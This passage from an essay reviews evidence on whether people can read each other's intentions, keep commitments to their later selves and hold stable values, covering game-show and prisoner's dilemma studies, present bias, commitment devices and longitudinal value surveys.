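|---|---|---|
| Acts boldly | $100,000 | −$10 (the interviewer laughs) |
| Acts timidly | $100,000 | $0 |

By the time the candidate has to act, the interviewer already has an impression of him. Boldness gains him nothing if the impression was good and costs him $10 if it was bad, so causal decision theory recommends timidity. But a candidate who is going to be timid knows it and looks shy when he walks in.

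In Soares's version, the candidate's manner always matches what he is going to do. Suppose instead that the interviewer reads him correctly with probability q. His average payoffs are then:

- If he is bold: 100,000q − 10(1 − q)
- If he is timid: 100,000(1 − q)

A bold candidate gets more money on average than a timid one when the interviewer's accuracy, q, is greater than 100,010/200,010, or about 50.0025%. If the interviewer is right 55% of the time, the bold candidate averages $54,995.50 and the timid one averages $45,000.

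Soares grants that a causal decision theorist who knew about the interview in advance would resolve to be bold. But the theorist would then have to keep that resolution during the interview, when timidity is the rational choice according to causal decision theory.

### A lift out of the desert

The philosopher Derek Parfit invented a more dramatic case, which Arbital's *Newcomblike decision problems* summarizes. A selfish man is dying in the desert. A truck driver who is very good at reading faces offers to take him to the city if he promises to pay $1,000 on arrival. Once he is in the city, paying gains him nothing, so he would rather keep the money. If the driver can see this in his face, she leaves him in the desert.

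This is in one way harder than Newcomb's problem. One-boxing is at least evidence that the closed box contains the money, but paying gives the man in the city no new evidence that he survives, because he already knows he is alive. So under both evidential and causal decision theory, he should not pay. An updateless agent would pay, for the same reason it pays Omega after losing the coin toss.

Many people would pay without consulting any theory, because they would feel terrible if they didn't. The economist Robert Frank built a theory of the emotions on this in *Passions within Reason* (1988). *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins 2012) explains the theory as one in which emotions work as commitment devices. Guilt stops people from cheating when they could expect to gain by it, and anger makes them punish a cheat even when they lose more than they gain by doing so. According to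 Prospect's *Virtue is a grace*, Frank thinks that these feelings put people at a disadvantage in the short term but benefit them in the long term.

Guilt helps the hitchhiker only if it makes him pay and the driver can see that he is the kind of person who would feel guilty. Otherwise she has no reason to prefer him to a cheat. But if she can see it, cheats have a reason to imitate him. Frank answers that real emotion shows in ways that are hard to fake. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes an evolutionary arms race between reading other people and manipulating them, which the manipulators might win because successful cheating is so rewarding. Theory doesn't settle who is ahead, but experiments can help.

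### Guessing what strangers will do

Frank ran such an experiment with Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan in 1993. Strangers talked in groups of three for half an hour, knowing that they would then play a prisoner's dilemma with each other. Each player got $2 if both cooperated and $1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got $3 and the other got nothing. So everybody had a reason to look like a cooperator. Frank and his colleagues reported that the players' predictions of each other's choices beat chance by 11 percentage points.

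*Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?* (Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven, 2012) objects to this definition of chance. Suppose that 75% of players cooperate, and a guesser predicts cooperation for a random 75% of them. She will be right 62.5% of the time on average, so beating chance by 11 points means being right 73.5% of the time. But she would be right 75% of the time if she always guessed "cooperate". The paper concludes that the guessers in this experiment did no better than chance.

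They are right about the hit rate, but a better measure for our purposes is how much more often someone expects cooperation from people who will cooperate than from people who won't. I'll call this difference the reading gap. Someone who guesses "cooperate" every time is often right, but her reading gap is zero because she expects the same from cooperators and defectors, so the people she is judging gain nothing by cooperating.

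*We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) pooled six experiments of this type, including Frank's and three new ones. The odds that a guesser predicted cooperation were 2.19 times as high when the partner cooperated as when the partner defected. This corresponds to a reading gap of at most about 19 percentage points, for example if guessers expected cooperation from 60% of cooperators and 41% of defectors. The results varied a lot. One of the three new experiments found no sign of accuracy, while in another the odds were four times as high for cooperators as for defectors.

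People seem to do worse when they don't know there will be a game. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013), 105 students chatted in groups of three for ten minutes before hearing about the prisoner's dilemma. They guessed their partner's choice correctly 109 times out of 206, when chance would have given about 108. In 87% of cases, they expected their partner to make the same choice they had just made toward that partner. Defectors may have preferred to think the other person was a defector too.

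Belot and colleagues studied decisions with larger stakes. They showed 169 people clips from a Dutch game show in which two finalists each choose whether to share or grab a pot of money, typically about €1,700. If both share, they get half each. If only one grabs, that player takes everything, and if both grab, they get nothing. Viewers put the chance of sharing 7 percentage points higher for players who shared than for players who grabbed.

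*Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2025) reports a similar test in which 615 people watched clips from the British show *Golden Balls*. Contestants chose to "split" or "steal" a prize that averaged over £13,000. The viewers' error rates imply that they expected a split from roughly 60% of the contestants who split and 54% of those who stole, a reading gap of about six points. Some viewers were told the right answer after each clip, but they did no better.

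| What people saw | Their guesses that were right | Score for always guessing the commoner choice |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch show (Belot and colleagues) | 52% | 57% |
| *Golden Balls* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy) | 53.5% | 54% |
| Ten minutes of small talk (Manson and colleagues) | 53% | 66% |

Photographs may not help people judge whether a stranger will return their trust. Several earlier studies found that people could tell from a face, with a hit rate of about 55%. But Jaeger, Oud and colleagues (2022) point out in *Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?* that many of these studies used the same set of photographs, and some deliberately used the faces that earlier participants had judged most accurately.

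Jaeger and colleagues took new photographs of 31 people who had already decided how much money to return to anyone who trusted them. Students in Zurich then chose, for each face, whether to send that person 10 Swiss francs, which the experimenters would triple. They sent money more often to people who looked trustworthy, but no more often to people who actually were. Those who saw unaltered photographs earned 257 francs on average, compared with an expected 260 for deciding at random and 310 for never trusting anyone. In a second study, 266 students who were paid more for more accurate predictions could not tell who was trustworthy either.

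### Promises

What people say can be more informative than how they look. On the Dutch show, 73% of the players who promised to share without being asked did share, compared with 28% of those who made no promise and 26% of those who promised only because the host asked. Viewers recognized an unprompted promise as a good sign, but it raised their estimates of the player's chance of sharing by only about 5 points.

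They also couldn't tell which of the unprompted promises were lies. They did better with answers to the host's surprise question. On average, they raised their estimate from 43% to 53% when the player was telling the truth, and lowered it from 56% to 52% when the player was lying. This is the best evidence in the study that people reveal whether they are lying, but only 35 of the predictions were about players who answered truthfully.

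Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg studied promises in a trust game, in which one player can hand over money and has to hope that the other will return some of the proceeds. Players could write messages in their own words. Belot and colleagues report that personal promises were effective and impersonal ones were not, and suggest that people may expect to feel guiltier about breaking a promise they chose to make.

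These results support the part of Frank's theory that says feelings can hold people to their word. They give less support to the claim that others can see those feelings, since viewers picked up only a small part of what they could have learned from an unprompted promise. Promises are also not leaks in Soares's sense, because the speaker decides whether to make one.

### How good a reader has to be

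A small reading gap can be worth a great deal or nothing, depending on the stakes. In the interview, boldness risks $10 for the chance of $100,000, so a gap of a hundredth of a percentage point is always enough to make boldness worthwhile. If the hitchhiker values his life at $1 million, a gap of a tenth of a percentage point is enough to make paying worthwhile.

Frank's prisoner's dilemma requires much more accurate prediction. Let a be the chance that your partner cooperates if you are going to cooperate, and b the chance if you are going to defect. Cooperating earns you 2a dollars on average. Defecting earns you 3b + (1 − b), or 1 + 2b. So cooperating earns more only if a exceeds b by more than 50 percentage points. The pooled experiments suggest that the gap is 19 points at most, and it would be that large only if partners always acted on their predictions.

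On the game shows, a player who shares gives up half the pot whenever the opponent shares. Sharing therefore pays only if opponents are more than twice as likely to share with sharers as with grabbers. The results of the Dutch show imply that 44% of sharers and 42% of grabbers had an opponent who shared. On average, grabbers took about 42% of the pot and sharers about 22%. The typical pot was about twice as large when both players shared as when only one did, so the two groups won roughly similar amounts in euros. But a sharer whose opponent also shared could have won twice as much by grabbing.

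So Soares's argument works best when people gain a lot by looking trustworthy and give up little by being trustworthy, as is often the case when getting hired or finding a flat. It works badly when the temptation to cheat is about as large as the benefit of being trusted. Someone who cheats a stranger in that situation is not usually making the two-boxer's mistake, because the stranger could hardly tell what they intended.

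An algorithm can read contestants' intentions better than people do. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy trained one on contestants' faces, voices and words, along with facts such as their age and the size of the prize. It correctly predicted 65.6% of choices in clips it was not trained on. Its error rates imply a reading gap of roughly 32 points. If opponents had split only with contestants the algorithm predicted would split, splitting would have paid about as well as stealing.

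### Clues that stay the same

That calculation assumes that the clues the algorithm used would have been different if a contestant had switched from stealing to splitting. Some clues wouldn't have changed, such as age, which was one of the most useful because older contestants stole less.

In philosophers' standard example of this, smoking is harmless, but one gene causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes. Smoking is then evidence that you have the gene, but quitting wouldn't remove it. Soares excludes such cases by requiring that a person who was going to act differently would have revealed different information. You can't tell from a predictor's hit rate whether this condition holds, because a predictor can do well by using clues that don't depend on the decision.

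Studies of photographs are especially weak evidence that people can read intentions. A neutral portrait might reveal something about a person's character, but it is unlikely to reveal what he will decide this afternoon. Slepian and Ames (2016) link trustworthy-looking faces to honest behaviour through people's expectations of how others will judge them. Perhaps a man whom everyone has always trusted comes to expect trust and behaves honestly as a result, but his face will be the same on a day when he decides to lie.

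Lie-detection experiments are better evidence, because the experimenters typically tell people whether to lie. Observers who do better than chance must be picking up something about the lie itself, not just about the sort of person who lies. Belot and colleagues cite a review that found untrained observers were right about 54% of the time. If half the statements are lies, this is a gap of 8 points. (The gap might be larger for people who choose to lie, since people told to lie may feel less guilty.) So people do leak the kind of information Soares needs, but not much of it.

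The condition can also fail in the job interview. A shy man might read Soares's essay on the train and resolve to be bold, but still blush as he walks in. The interviewer will laugh at him, and his resolution will have cost him $10. In the desert, the hitchhiker might sincerely intend to pay and only think of a good excuse for not paying once he is in the city, so the driver could not have seen the excuse in the hitchhiker's face.

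### Reputation

Another objection is that people are honest because they will meet again. A builder who does careful work because his customers talk to each other is responding to the consequences of his actions, which causal decision theory can explain. Soares concedes that people commonly trace honour and reputation to life in small tribes, where people dealt with each other repeatedly, but he replies that the same habits still work in one-off encounters.

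Clearly one-off encounters are hard to find. Sparks and colleagues doubt that students who have just spent half an hour talking to someone from their own university believe the game will have no consequences. Even pictures of eyes on the wall can make people more cooperative. In Sparks and colleagues' own experiments, predictions were most accurate when players knew the others would find out what they had done. Contestants on television have even more reason to think about their reputations. So when people cooperate in these experiments, we can't infer that they do it because others can read their intentions.

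Soares also points out that people seldom make big decisions about each other, such as whether to share a house, before getting to know each other. There is little evidence on whether friends read each other better than strangers do, though one would expect them to. Sparks and colleagues found that the few pairs in an earlier experiment who already knew each other made perfect predictions. In one of their own experiments, acquaintances were right 70% of the time, below the 74.5% expected by chance. Even if friends are very good at reading each other, they also have the most to lose from being caught cheating, so reputation may explain their honesty just as well.

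### Honour

People who are honest only to protect their reputations don't face a Newcomb-like problem. When someone really can read their intentions, a sense of honour lets them avoid the problem without solving it. Suppose Parfit's hitchhiker would feel so guilty about breaking his promise that he would happily pay $1,000 to avoid the guilt. He then prefers to pay, and should do so even under causal decision theory. But he prefers to pay only because he isn't entirely selfish, so his case doesn't explain why a selfish man should pay.

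Honour has limits that a general solution would not have. Guilt may be enough to make the hitchhiker pay $1,000 but not $100,000, and a perceptive driver would see that too. Honour doesn't help the shy candidate, who has made no promise to anybody. It can also leave you worse off when nobody can read you, as it did the players who shared on the Dutch show, if money was all they wanted. And a man who lacks honour can't acquire it when he sees the truck coming. It has to come from something earlier, such as his upbringing or the Approval Reward that Byrnes describes.

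This gives the dissolution claim some support, since an honourable man can get his lift without a decision theory. But a driver who was any good at reading faces would leave a man with the same muddled habits and no sense of guilt in the desert.

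## Experiments on whether people can rely on their later selves

Anyone who makes a plan relies on a later self to carry it out. People don't run into the Löbian obstacle when they do this, but they often know that they will want something different when the time comes, which is a simpler reason for doubt.

### A hundred dollars now

Suppose that a woman values a sum of money by dividing it by one plus the number of days she has to wait:

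value = amount / (1 + delay in days)

She can have $100 on day 30 or $150 on day 31. Her preference depends on when she compares them:

| Day of comparison | Value of $100 on day 30 | Value of $150 on day 31 | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100/31 = 3.23 | 150/32 = 4.69 | $150 |
| 28 | 100/3 = 33.33 | 150/4 = 37.50 | $150 |
| 29 | 100/2 = 50 | 150/3 = 50 | Neither |
| 30 | 100/1 = 100 | 150/2 = 75 | $100 |

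A woman can take $100 on day 30 or $150 on day 31. For four weeks she prefers to wait for the $150, but on day 30 she takes the $100, though she has learned nothing new. An extra day hardly matters to her when both sums are a month away. On day 30, however, having to wait until tomorrow halves the value of the $150 to her, which makes it worth less than $100 today. Economists call her switch a preference reversal and the extra weight on immediate rewards present bias.

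Impatience alone doesn't cause reversals. If she took 1% off the value of money for each day of delay, the $150 would be worth 1.485 times as much to her as the $100 on every day of the month.

By Demski and his co-authors' definition, this woman doesn't trust herself, since on day 0 she would gladly modify the person who will choose on day 30. Her distrust involves no formal proof. The dissolution claim is backwards for this kind of self-trust, because the problem comes from her shifting scale of values and not from idealizing her. An idealized agent with one fixed scale would keep the same preference all month.

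The economist Robert Strotz published an early model of such reversals in 1955. Economists now call people "sophisticated" if they foresee their own reversals and "naive" if they don't. A naive person plans to wait for the $150 and is surprised when she changes her mind on day 30. Strotz argued that a sophisticated person can restrict her later choices in advance or, if she can't, pick the best plan that she will actually follow.

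Picking the best plan she will follow can leave the woman worse off than not foreseeing that she will change her mind. Suppose she can have $45 today, $80 tomorrow or $150 the day after. Today these are worth 45, 40 and 50 to her. If she is naive, she turns down the $45 to wait for the $150, but tomorrow the $80 will be worth 80 to her and the $150 only 75, so she will take the $80. If she is sophisticated, she knows that she won't hold out for the $150, so she compares only the $45 and the $80 and takes the $45, which is worth more to her today. She ends up with $35 less than if she were naive. If a bank could lock her in until the third day, she would get the $150, and she would pay almost $5 today for the lock.

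### Predicting one's own effort

Experimenters usually fit a simpler formula, in which people multiply the value of anything delayed by a factor β. A β of 1 means no present bias. A person who preferred $100 today to $150 tomorrow would have a β below about two thirds.

Most measured biases are milder than that. In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019), 100 people chose over seven weeks how much dull transcription to do for various wages, either immediately or on later dates. They chose 10 to 12% fewer tasks when the work was immediate, which gave an estimated β of 0.83, where 1 would mean no present bias. They also predicted their own choices, and the estimates imply that they anticipated at most 24% of their present bias.

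People looked more self-aware in a newer experiment. In *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) paid 80 people a few pence per task to type out strings of characters over three days. Participants chose 14% fewer tasks for the same day than for a future day. They had predicted a difference of 10%, so they foresaw about three quarters of it.

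The reason these results differ so much is unclear. The difference can't be explained by the earlier method's assumption that people are equally biased, and equally self-aware, about work and about money. Cerrone and colleagues criticize this assumption, but they find that it makes people look more self-aware than they are, and Augenblick and Rabin's participants looked less self-aware than the new ones. The new participants predicted their choices only one day ahead, which may be easier. The estimates are also imprecise. When Cerrone and colleagues fitted the β formula, they could not rule out that people expected no bias at all.

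Their experiment also counts against using money as the main example. They paid everyone on the third day, which let them separate the effects of immediate work and immediate pay, and they found no present bias over money on average. About half of the participants leaned towards early payment and half towards late payment. This makes some sense, because people can save or borrow money but not the effort of typing.

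But their experiment may underestimate present bias. Each day, the researchers randomly picked one of the decisions a participant had made about that day's work, and only that one took effect, so no decision was certain to matter. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide thirty to fifty minutes of work between two weeks, and found far greater present bias when a choice had a consequence that was both immediate and certain.

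A reversal can have causes other than a failure of self-trust. A man who agrees on Monday to work on Friday may miss work that day because he has caught a cold. Cerrone and her colleagues summarize work by Strack and Taubinsky showing that an observer who sees only which option people choose can't distinguish such cases from present bias. The observer also needs to know how strongly people prefer one option to the other.

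The earlier self may not be the wiser one. In an experiment by Augenblick and Rabin, participants chose 4 to 12% fewer tasks when they decided just after finishing some work than when they decided just before it. The rested participants may have forgotten how dull the work was, or the tired ones may have exaggerated it.

According to Cerrone and her colleagues, Anastassia Fedyk found that people predict others' present bias better than their own. So a friend may know better than you do whether you will do your taxes on Sunday.

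### Locked savings and smokers' deposits

A sophisticated person should want commitment devices, and researchers have offered people many of them. For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with a rural bank in the Philippines to offer 710 of its clients an account that locked their money until they reached a date or a total they had chosen. Although the account paid no more interest than an ordinary one, 202 people (28%) opened it, and most of them also paid a small fee for a savings box that only the bank could unlock.

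After a year, clients who received the offer had increased their balances by an average of 411 pesos (about $8) more than clients the bank left alone, a difference of roughly 81% of what they had held at the start. But half of the locked accounts received no deposit after the first, and only 6 of the 62 clients who had set a target sum reached it.

The lock may not explain the whole increase in savings. The bank also sent people to visit a third group of clients and encourage them to save in their existing accounts. Ashraf and colleagues could not distinguish this group's average savings from those of the clients offered the locked account, although the clients offered the lock were about 6 percentage points more likely to have increased their savings at all.

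In a survey before the offer, some people said they would take a smaller sum now over a larger one in a month, but would wait for the larger sum if both were six months further off. Women who answered this way were about 16 percentage points more likely to open the account. This is some evidence that they knew about their own reversals, but the effect for men was small and unclear. The women may also have wanted a locked account to keep money away from relatives.

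Smoking gives a cleaner test because people rarely smoke under pressure from relatives. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered 781 Filipino smokers a contract to deposit their own money for six months and then take a urine test. The bank would return the money if they passed and give it to charity if they failed. Only 83 signed. They deposited an average of about 550 pesos, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes in that time, and 66% of them failed.

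The offer still seems to have helped. In a surprise test after a year, when nobody still had money at stake, smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than smokers who hadn't. That is a large effect for smoking, since only about 9 to 15% of the comparison group passed.

However, the deposits probably don't explain the whole difference. In the largest wave of the experiment, about 15 more of the people who received the offer passed than the comparison group's rate would predict, but only 9 of those who passed had signed a contract. The rest of the difference may be due to chance, or the offer may have prompted some people to try quitting without a contract, a possibility that Giné and colleagues raise.

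### Choosing the wrong commitment

People often break the commitments they choose. In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) offered people in low-income areas of the Philippines an account that required regular deposits. Clients chose the penalty they would pay to charity if they missed them. Of those offered the account, 27% accepted. By the dates people had set for their savings goals, the offer had raised average savings by 429 pesos, about three times as much as an offer of Ashraf's locked account, which John also tested. But 55% of the clients defaulted and paid a penalty of 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage.

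Most clients either completed the whole plan or stopped right after the opening deposit. Bad luck doesn't explain this pattern well, since illnesses and job losses would have made people stop at every stage of the plan. John suspects that people chose penalties that were too small because they only partly understood their own bias.

For example, suppose a man plans to deposit $10 for a later benefit worth $12. His β is 0.70 but he believes it is 0.80, which are two of Cerrone and her colleagues' estimates for work. He expects the benefit to feel like 0.80 × $12 = $9.60 on the day of the deposit, so he agrees in advance to a 50-cent penalty for not paying in, thinking it will be enough. When the day comes, the benefit feels like 0.70 × $12 = $8.40, and only a penalty of more than $1.60 would make him deposit. He keeps the $10, pays the 50 cents and saves nothing. If he had been entirely unaware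 of his bias, he would have seen no need for a penalty, so his partial awareness has left him 50 cents worse off.

John also compared how often people followed through in other studies. One was Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier's 2006 study of American gyms, where members paid a flat fee in advance for unlimited visits. Most of them went so rarely that paying for each visit would have been cheaper, by about $600 per membership on average.

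| Commitment | Accepted it | Followed through |
|---|---|---|
| Locked savings account (Ashraf and colleagues) | 28% | 50% made a second deposit |
| Locked savings account (John) | 42% | 21% made a second deposit |
| Regular deposits with a penalty (John) | 27% | 45% completed the plan |
| Smokers' deposits (Giné and colleagues) | 11% | 34% passed the test after six months |
| Gym membership (DellaVigna and Malmendier) | All were members | Under 20% (monthly) or 25% (annual) went often enough to save money |

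A smoker who fails to quit and forfeits his deposit may still have benefited by smoking less in the meantime, and some of Giné's clients said they had smoked less. But a man who opens an account, never deposits anything and then pays a penalty would have been better off not opening it.

Deadlines, probably the most familiar commitment device, have also done badly in recent tests. In 2002, Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch reported that people proofread better with evenly spaced deadlines than with a single final deadline, and that self-imposed deadlines helped somewhat. Hyndman and Bisin repeated the experiment in *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”* (2025), giving 124 people three weeks to correct three texts. They wrote new materials because Ariely and Wertenbroch no longer had the instructions. About nine in ten people who could set themselves binding deadlines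 did so, but neither these deadlines nor imposed ones made much difference to the results. Many participants never handed in some of the texts.

Hyndman and Bisin also describe an experiment in which people earned $95 if they studied for 75 hours over five weeks. Over 60% succeeded when they had only the final deadline, and about 40% when they also had to meet weekly targets. Weekly targets take away the option of catching up after a bad week.

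### Paying to go to the gym less

Economists have often treated demand for commitment as proof that people know about their own present bias, reasoning that no one else would agree to a penalty with nothing to gain. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) tested this in *How are Preferences For Commitment Revealed?* by offering 1,292 gym members a choice between $80 with no conditions and $80 only if they went to the gym at least 12 times in the next month. Forty-nine percent chose the conditional $80.

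The researchers also offered members the opposite contract, which paid the $80 only if they went *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 28% and 34% accepted, depending on the number. A few people may want to exercise less, but that doesn't explain why those who accepted one kind of contract were more likely to accept the other. Carrera and colleagues attribute this to people misjudging what the contracts were worth, or trying to please the experimenters.

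A member who understood herself well would have good reason to refuse the contract. If she thinks she has a 60% chance of going 12 times, the conditional $80 is worth $48 on average, so she would give up $32 for some extra motivation. The deal looks even worse if she realizes she is less likely to go than she thought. When the researchers showed members their past attendance and told them how much others had overestimated theirs, demand for the contracts to go more often fell by 7 percentage points. The published version, *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), found little connection between accepting a contract and being present-biased, and estimated that offering these contracts left people worse off overall.

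These members did want to change their later behaviour, though. The researchers also asked them how much they would pay for a small reward for every visit. They would pay more than they expected to earn from the rewards, by $0.83 to $2.10 for each extra visit the rewards would cause. So the self-trust problem was real, but the contracts were a poor way to measure or treat it.

Commitment devices work around the self-trust problem without changing what the later self wants. They help some people, but someone else has to enforce them. They also require the self-knowledge that people lack, since someone who misjudges what they will do later will also misjudge what it takes to stop them. The fees and forfeited deposits show part of what the problem costs, though people paid some of that money because they were confused.

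### Plans and resolutions

Most people who keep a promise to themselves do so without a bank to enforce it. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that people make plans because they have too little time and attention to rethink everything at each moment. For example, someone might decide to fly to Boston on Friday and work out later how to get to the airport. The plan is useful only if she doesn't keep reconsidering whether to go.

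In later work on temptation, Bratman proposed a test for when to stick to a plan one no longer prefers. A planner has a reason to hold out if she expects that, at the end, she would be glad to have done so and would regret having given up. On day 30, the woman with the two sums can foresee that on day 31 she will wish she had waited for the $150, so she has a reason to wait.

This test doesn't help Parfit's hitchhiker. Once he is safe in the city, a selfish man will never regret keeping his $1,000. Bratman accepted a similar result for a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka, in which a billionaire pays a million dollars to anyone who intends tonight to drink a mildly harmful toxin tomorrow. Because the money arrives before the time for drinking, Bratman thought a rational person would by then have no reason to drink the toxin and, knowing this in advance, could not sincerely intend to.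 So his account supports sticking to a plan in cases of temptation, but not in cases where the benefit depends on someone predicting that you will.

Richard Holton, in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), was more concerned with what temptation does to a person's judgement. At a party, a man who has resolved to stop smoking wants a cigarette and also comes to think that one won't hurt. If he reconsiders his resolution then, he will probably decide to smoke, and the decision will seem reasonable to him. Holton concluded that it can be rational to have a habit of not reconsidering resolutions, and that weakness of will is giving them up too easily.

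This habit might also preserve foolish resolutions. Holton allowed people to reconsider when circumstances change in a way that matters, but a tempted person is good at finding such changes. Many people prefer to avoid temptation. Among smokers who signed Giné's contract, 66% said they tried to stay away from places that made them want to smoke, compared with 51% of those who refused it.

### When to trust a later opinion

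Self-trust also covers beliefs. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule for these, the reflection principle:

P_now(A, given that P_later(A) = x) = x

Here P_now and P_later are the probabilities that a person assigns to a statement A now and later. The principle is that you should already believe what you know you will believe later. Logical inductors come to do this in the long run. It is also sensible for a person wondering whether it will rain tomorrow, if their later self will have read the forecast.

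*A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (Spohn 2023) reviews the cases where the rule fails. People forget things, get tired, take drugs and give in to prejudices. A man who knows he had soup for lunch today also knows that in a year he won't remember what he ate, but that gives him no reason to doubt now that he had soup. And if a man expects to believe after six drinks that he can drive safely, he shouldn't believe it while he is sober. In 1995 van Fraassen answered that in such cases the person's "epistemic self", the part that forms beliefs, stops existing, so there is no later opinion to defer to. Spohn calls this strange, and it does seem too strong a claim about ordinary forgetting.

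Spohn's own solution adds the rule that, after a change for the worse, the later self should defer to what the earlier self believed. The two rules combine into one, that you should trust whichever of your two states of mind is better placed to judge. Holton's smoker seems to need this rule. He can predict that at the party he will think one cigarette harmless, and he is right not to believe it in advance. Once there, he ought to defer to his earlier self, who made the resolution.

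But Spohn leaves it to each person to judge which state is better, and temptation affects that judgement too. The man at the party and the drunk driver may both feel that they are finally seeing things in proportion. To apply Spohn's rule, they must first recognize that they are in the worse state, which is the hard part.

A locked account avoids this difficulty because the bank doesn't ask the client which of their selves was right. But an account that ignored every change of mind would be a bad arrangement. The bank in Ashraf's study made exceptions for clients who brought a hospital bill, a death certificate for a family member, or documents showing that they were moving away. The earlier self would have accepted these reasons too, and a client can't produce them just by wanting the money. No client used the exceptions in the first six months.

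## Long-running surveys of how people's values change

Value drift lasts longer than a lapse in self-control. A smoker who gives in at a party usually wants to quit again the next morning, but a man who devoted himself to politics at 20 may not care about it at 40, and may have no wish to care. Psychologists study such changes by repeatedly asking the same people about their values, in a few cases for more than 20 years.

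### Measuring a value

Most of this research uses a scheme that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz published in 1992. It arranges ten kinds of value in a circle, with values that are easy to pursue together next to each other and values that conflict on opposite sides.

| Group | Values | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature), benevolence (the welfare of people close to you) | Self-enhancement |
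| Self-enhancement | Power, achievement | Self-transcendence |
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation | Conservation |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Openness to change |

The tenth value, hedonism, lies between self-enhancement and openness. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) describes Schwartz's two main questionnaires. In one, people rate 57 value terms from −1 ("opposed to my values") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). In the other, they read short descriptions of imaginary people and say how similar each one is to them. Researchers often subtract a person's average rating from each answer, because the theory is about how important a value is compared with that person's other values. People's values tend to change in the way the circle predicts. In the four studies reported in *The structure of intraindividual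 value change*, when one value became more important to someone, its neighbours rose slightly and its opposites fell.

Suppose Anna rates security 6 and Ben rates it 2, and ten years later they have swapped. The average is still 4, though both have changed a lot. If instead everyone's rating rises by one point, the average changes but people stay in the same order. So researchers also calculate a correlation between people's earlier and later positions on each value, which is 1 if everyone keeps their place and 0 if earlier positions don't predict later ones. They can do the same for the order in which one person ranks all the values. The averages are the least useful of these figures for studying value drift, because drift happens to individuals.

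### How far adults move

Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, followed 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 for three years and found their value priorities "highly stable". The main exception was conservation values among women, which were most stable at age 50 and less so afterwards. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, surveyed 270 people in their twenties three times, four years apart. The correlations between successive surveys averaged 0.69 for the first interval and 0.77 for the second. *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood* (2019), a review of 25 adult samples, found moderate to high stability even when people went through potentially life-changing transitions. The changes were small and rarely went in the direction theory predicted.

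A Dutch panel seems to show much more change in people's values. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, analysed the answers of 1,599 people who took part seven times between 2008 and 2020. The correlation was 0.53 between one survey and the next, one to three years later, and averaged 0.44 over the whole 12 years. Real change at a steady pace can't fully explain this pattern, because six such steps would have brought the correlation down to about 0.02.

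Most of the early drop is therefore probably noise. People answer a little differently depending on their mood, or on whether they feel like a 5 or a 6 that day. Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, cite an average correlation of 0.75 after just six weeks, when few people's values can have changed much. A rough correction is possible, since

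measured correlation = reliability of the answers × true correlation.

If nobody's values changed between one Dutch survey and the next, the reliability of the answers was 0.53 and the true correlation over 12 years was 0.44/0.53, or about 0.83. Any real change between surveys would mean the answers were more reliable and the true correlation was lower, so 0.83 is an upper limit.

Leijen and colleagues also compared how each person ranked nine of the values in 2008 and in 2020. The median correlation between the two rankings was 0.70, but for a quarter of people it was below 0.47. The lowest was −0.97, an almost exact reversal, which means that either the person's values had changed or they had misread the scale. The youngest generation changed most, with an average correlation of 0.48, compared with 0.64 for the baby boomers.

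People who answer seven surveys in 12 years may be unusually steady. Smallenbroek and Stanciu used 10,860 members of the same panel, including many who had answered only once or twice, and also found that values kept changing in adulthood, more so among the young. In two German panels that ran for 18 and 26 years, Smallenbroek and colleagues found that all the values changed up to age 40. People put more weight on other people's welfare and on conservation as they got older, and less on power and success.

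Dramatic events may speed up changes in values. Pop and David (2026), in *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?*, pooled 35 studies and found an average change of about a third of a standard deviation. Conservation values changed by 0.94 standard deviations after war or terrorism, though this figure comes from only three samples. Education changed each group of values by 0.23 to 0.32, but the passage of time alone changed them by 0.28 to 0.46. The studies disagree so much that Pop and David don't trust the overall figure. All four groups of values also show a positive change of similar size, when opposite groups should move in opposite directions. The figures probably measure how far people moved in either direction, and noise would inflate them.

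These questionnaires can also miss changes that matter a lot to the person. A woman may put benevolence first at both 20 and 50, but be thinking of her comrades in the union at 20 and her grandchildren at 50. Her score would be the same even though the union had lost her support.

### Pledges that lapse

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, offers some evidence about more specific goals. Many of its members have pledged to give away at least 10% of their income for the rest of their working lives. In 2018 Joey Savoie, who has founded charities in the movement, reviewed 38 people he had known about five years earlier, when they were devoting roughly 10% or roughly 50% of their resources to it. More than half had since drifted away, though a smaller share of the 50% group had done so. Another estimate from about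 the same time, based on the movement's annual survey, was that around 60% of people stay for at least four or five years.

Neither figure is reliable. Savoie relied on people he knew and his own judgement of who had left, and people who leave a movement tend to stop filling in its surveys. People can also leave without ceasing to care. Some burn out, lose their jobs, or have children and run out of money, and others fall out with the movement but go on giving. Members sometimes call this "lifestyle drift", to distinguish it from a change in values.

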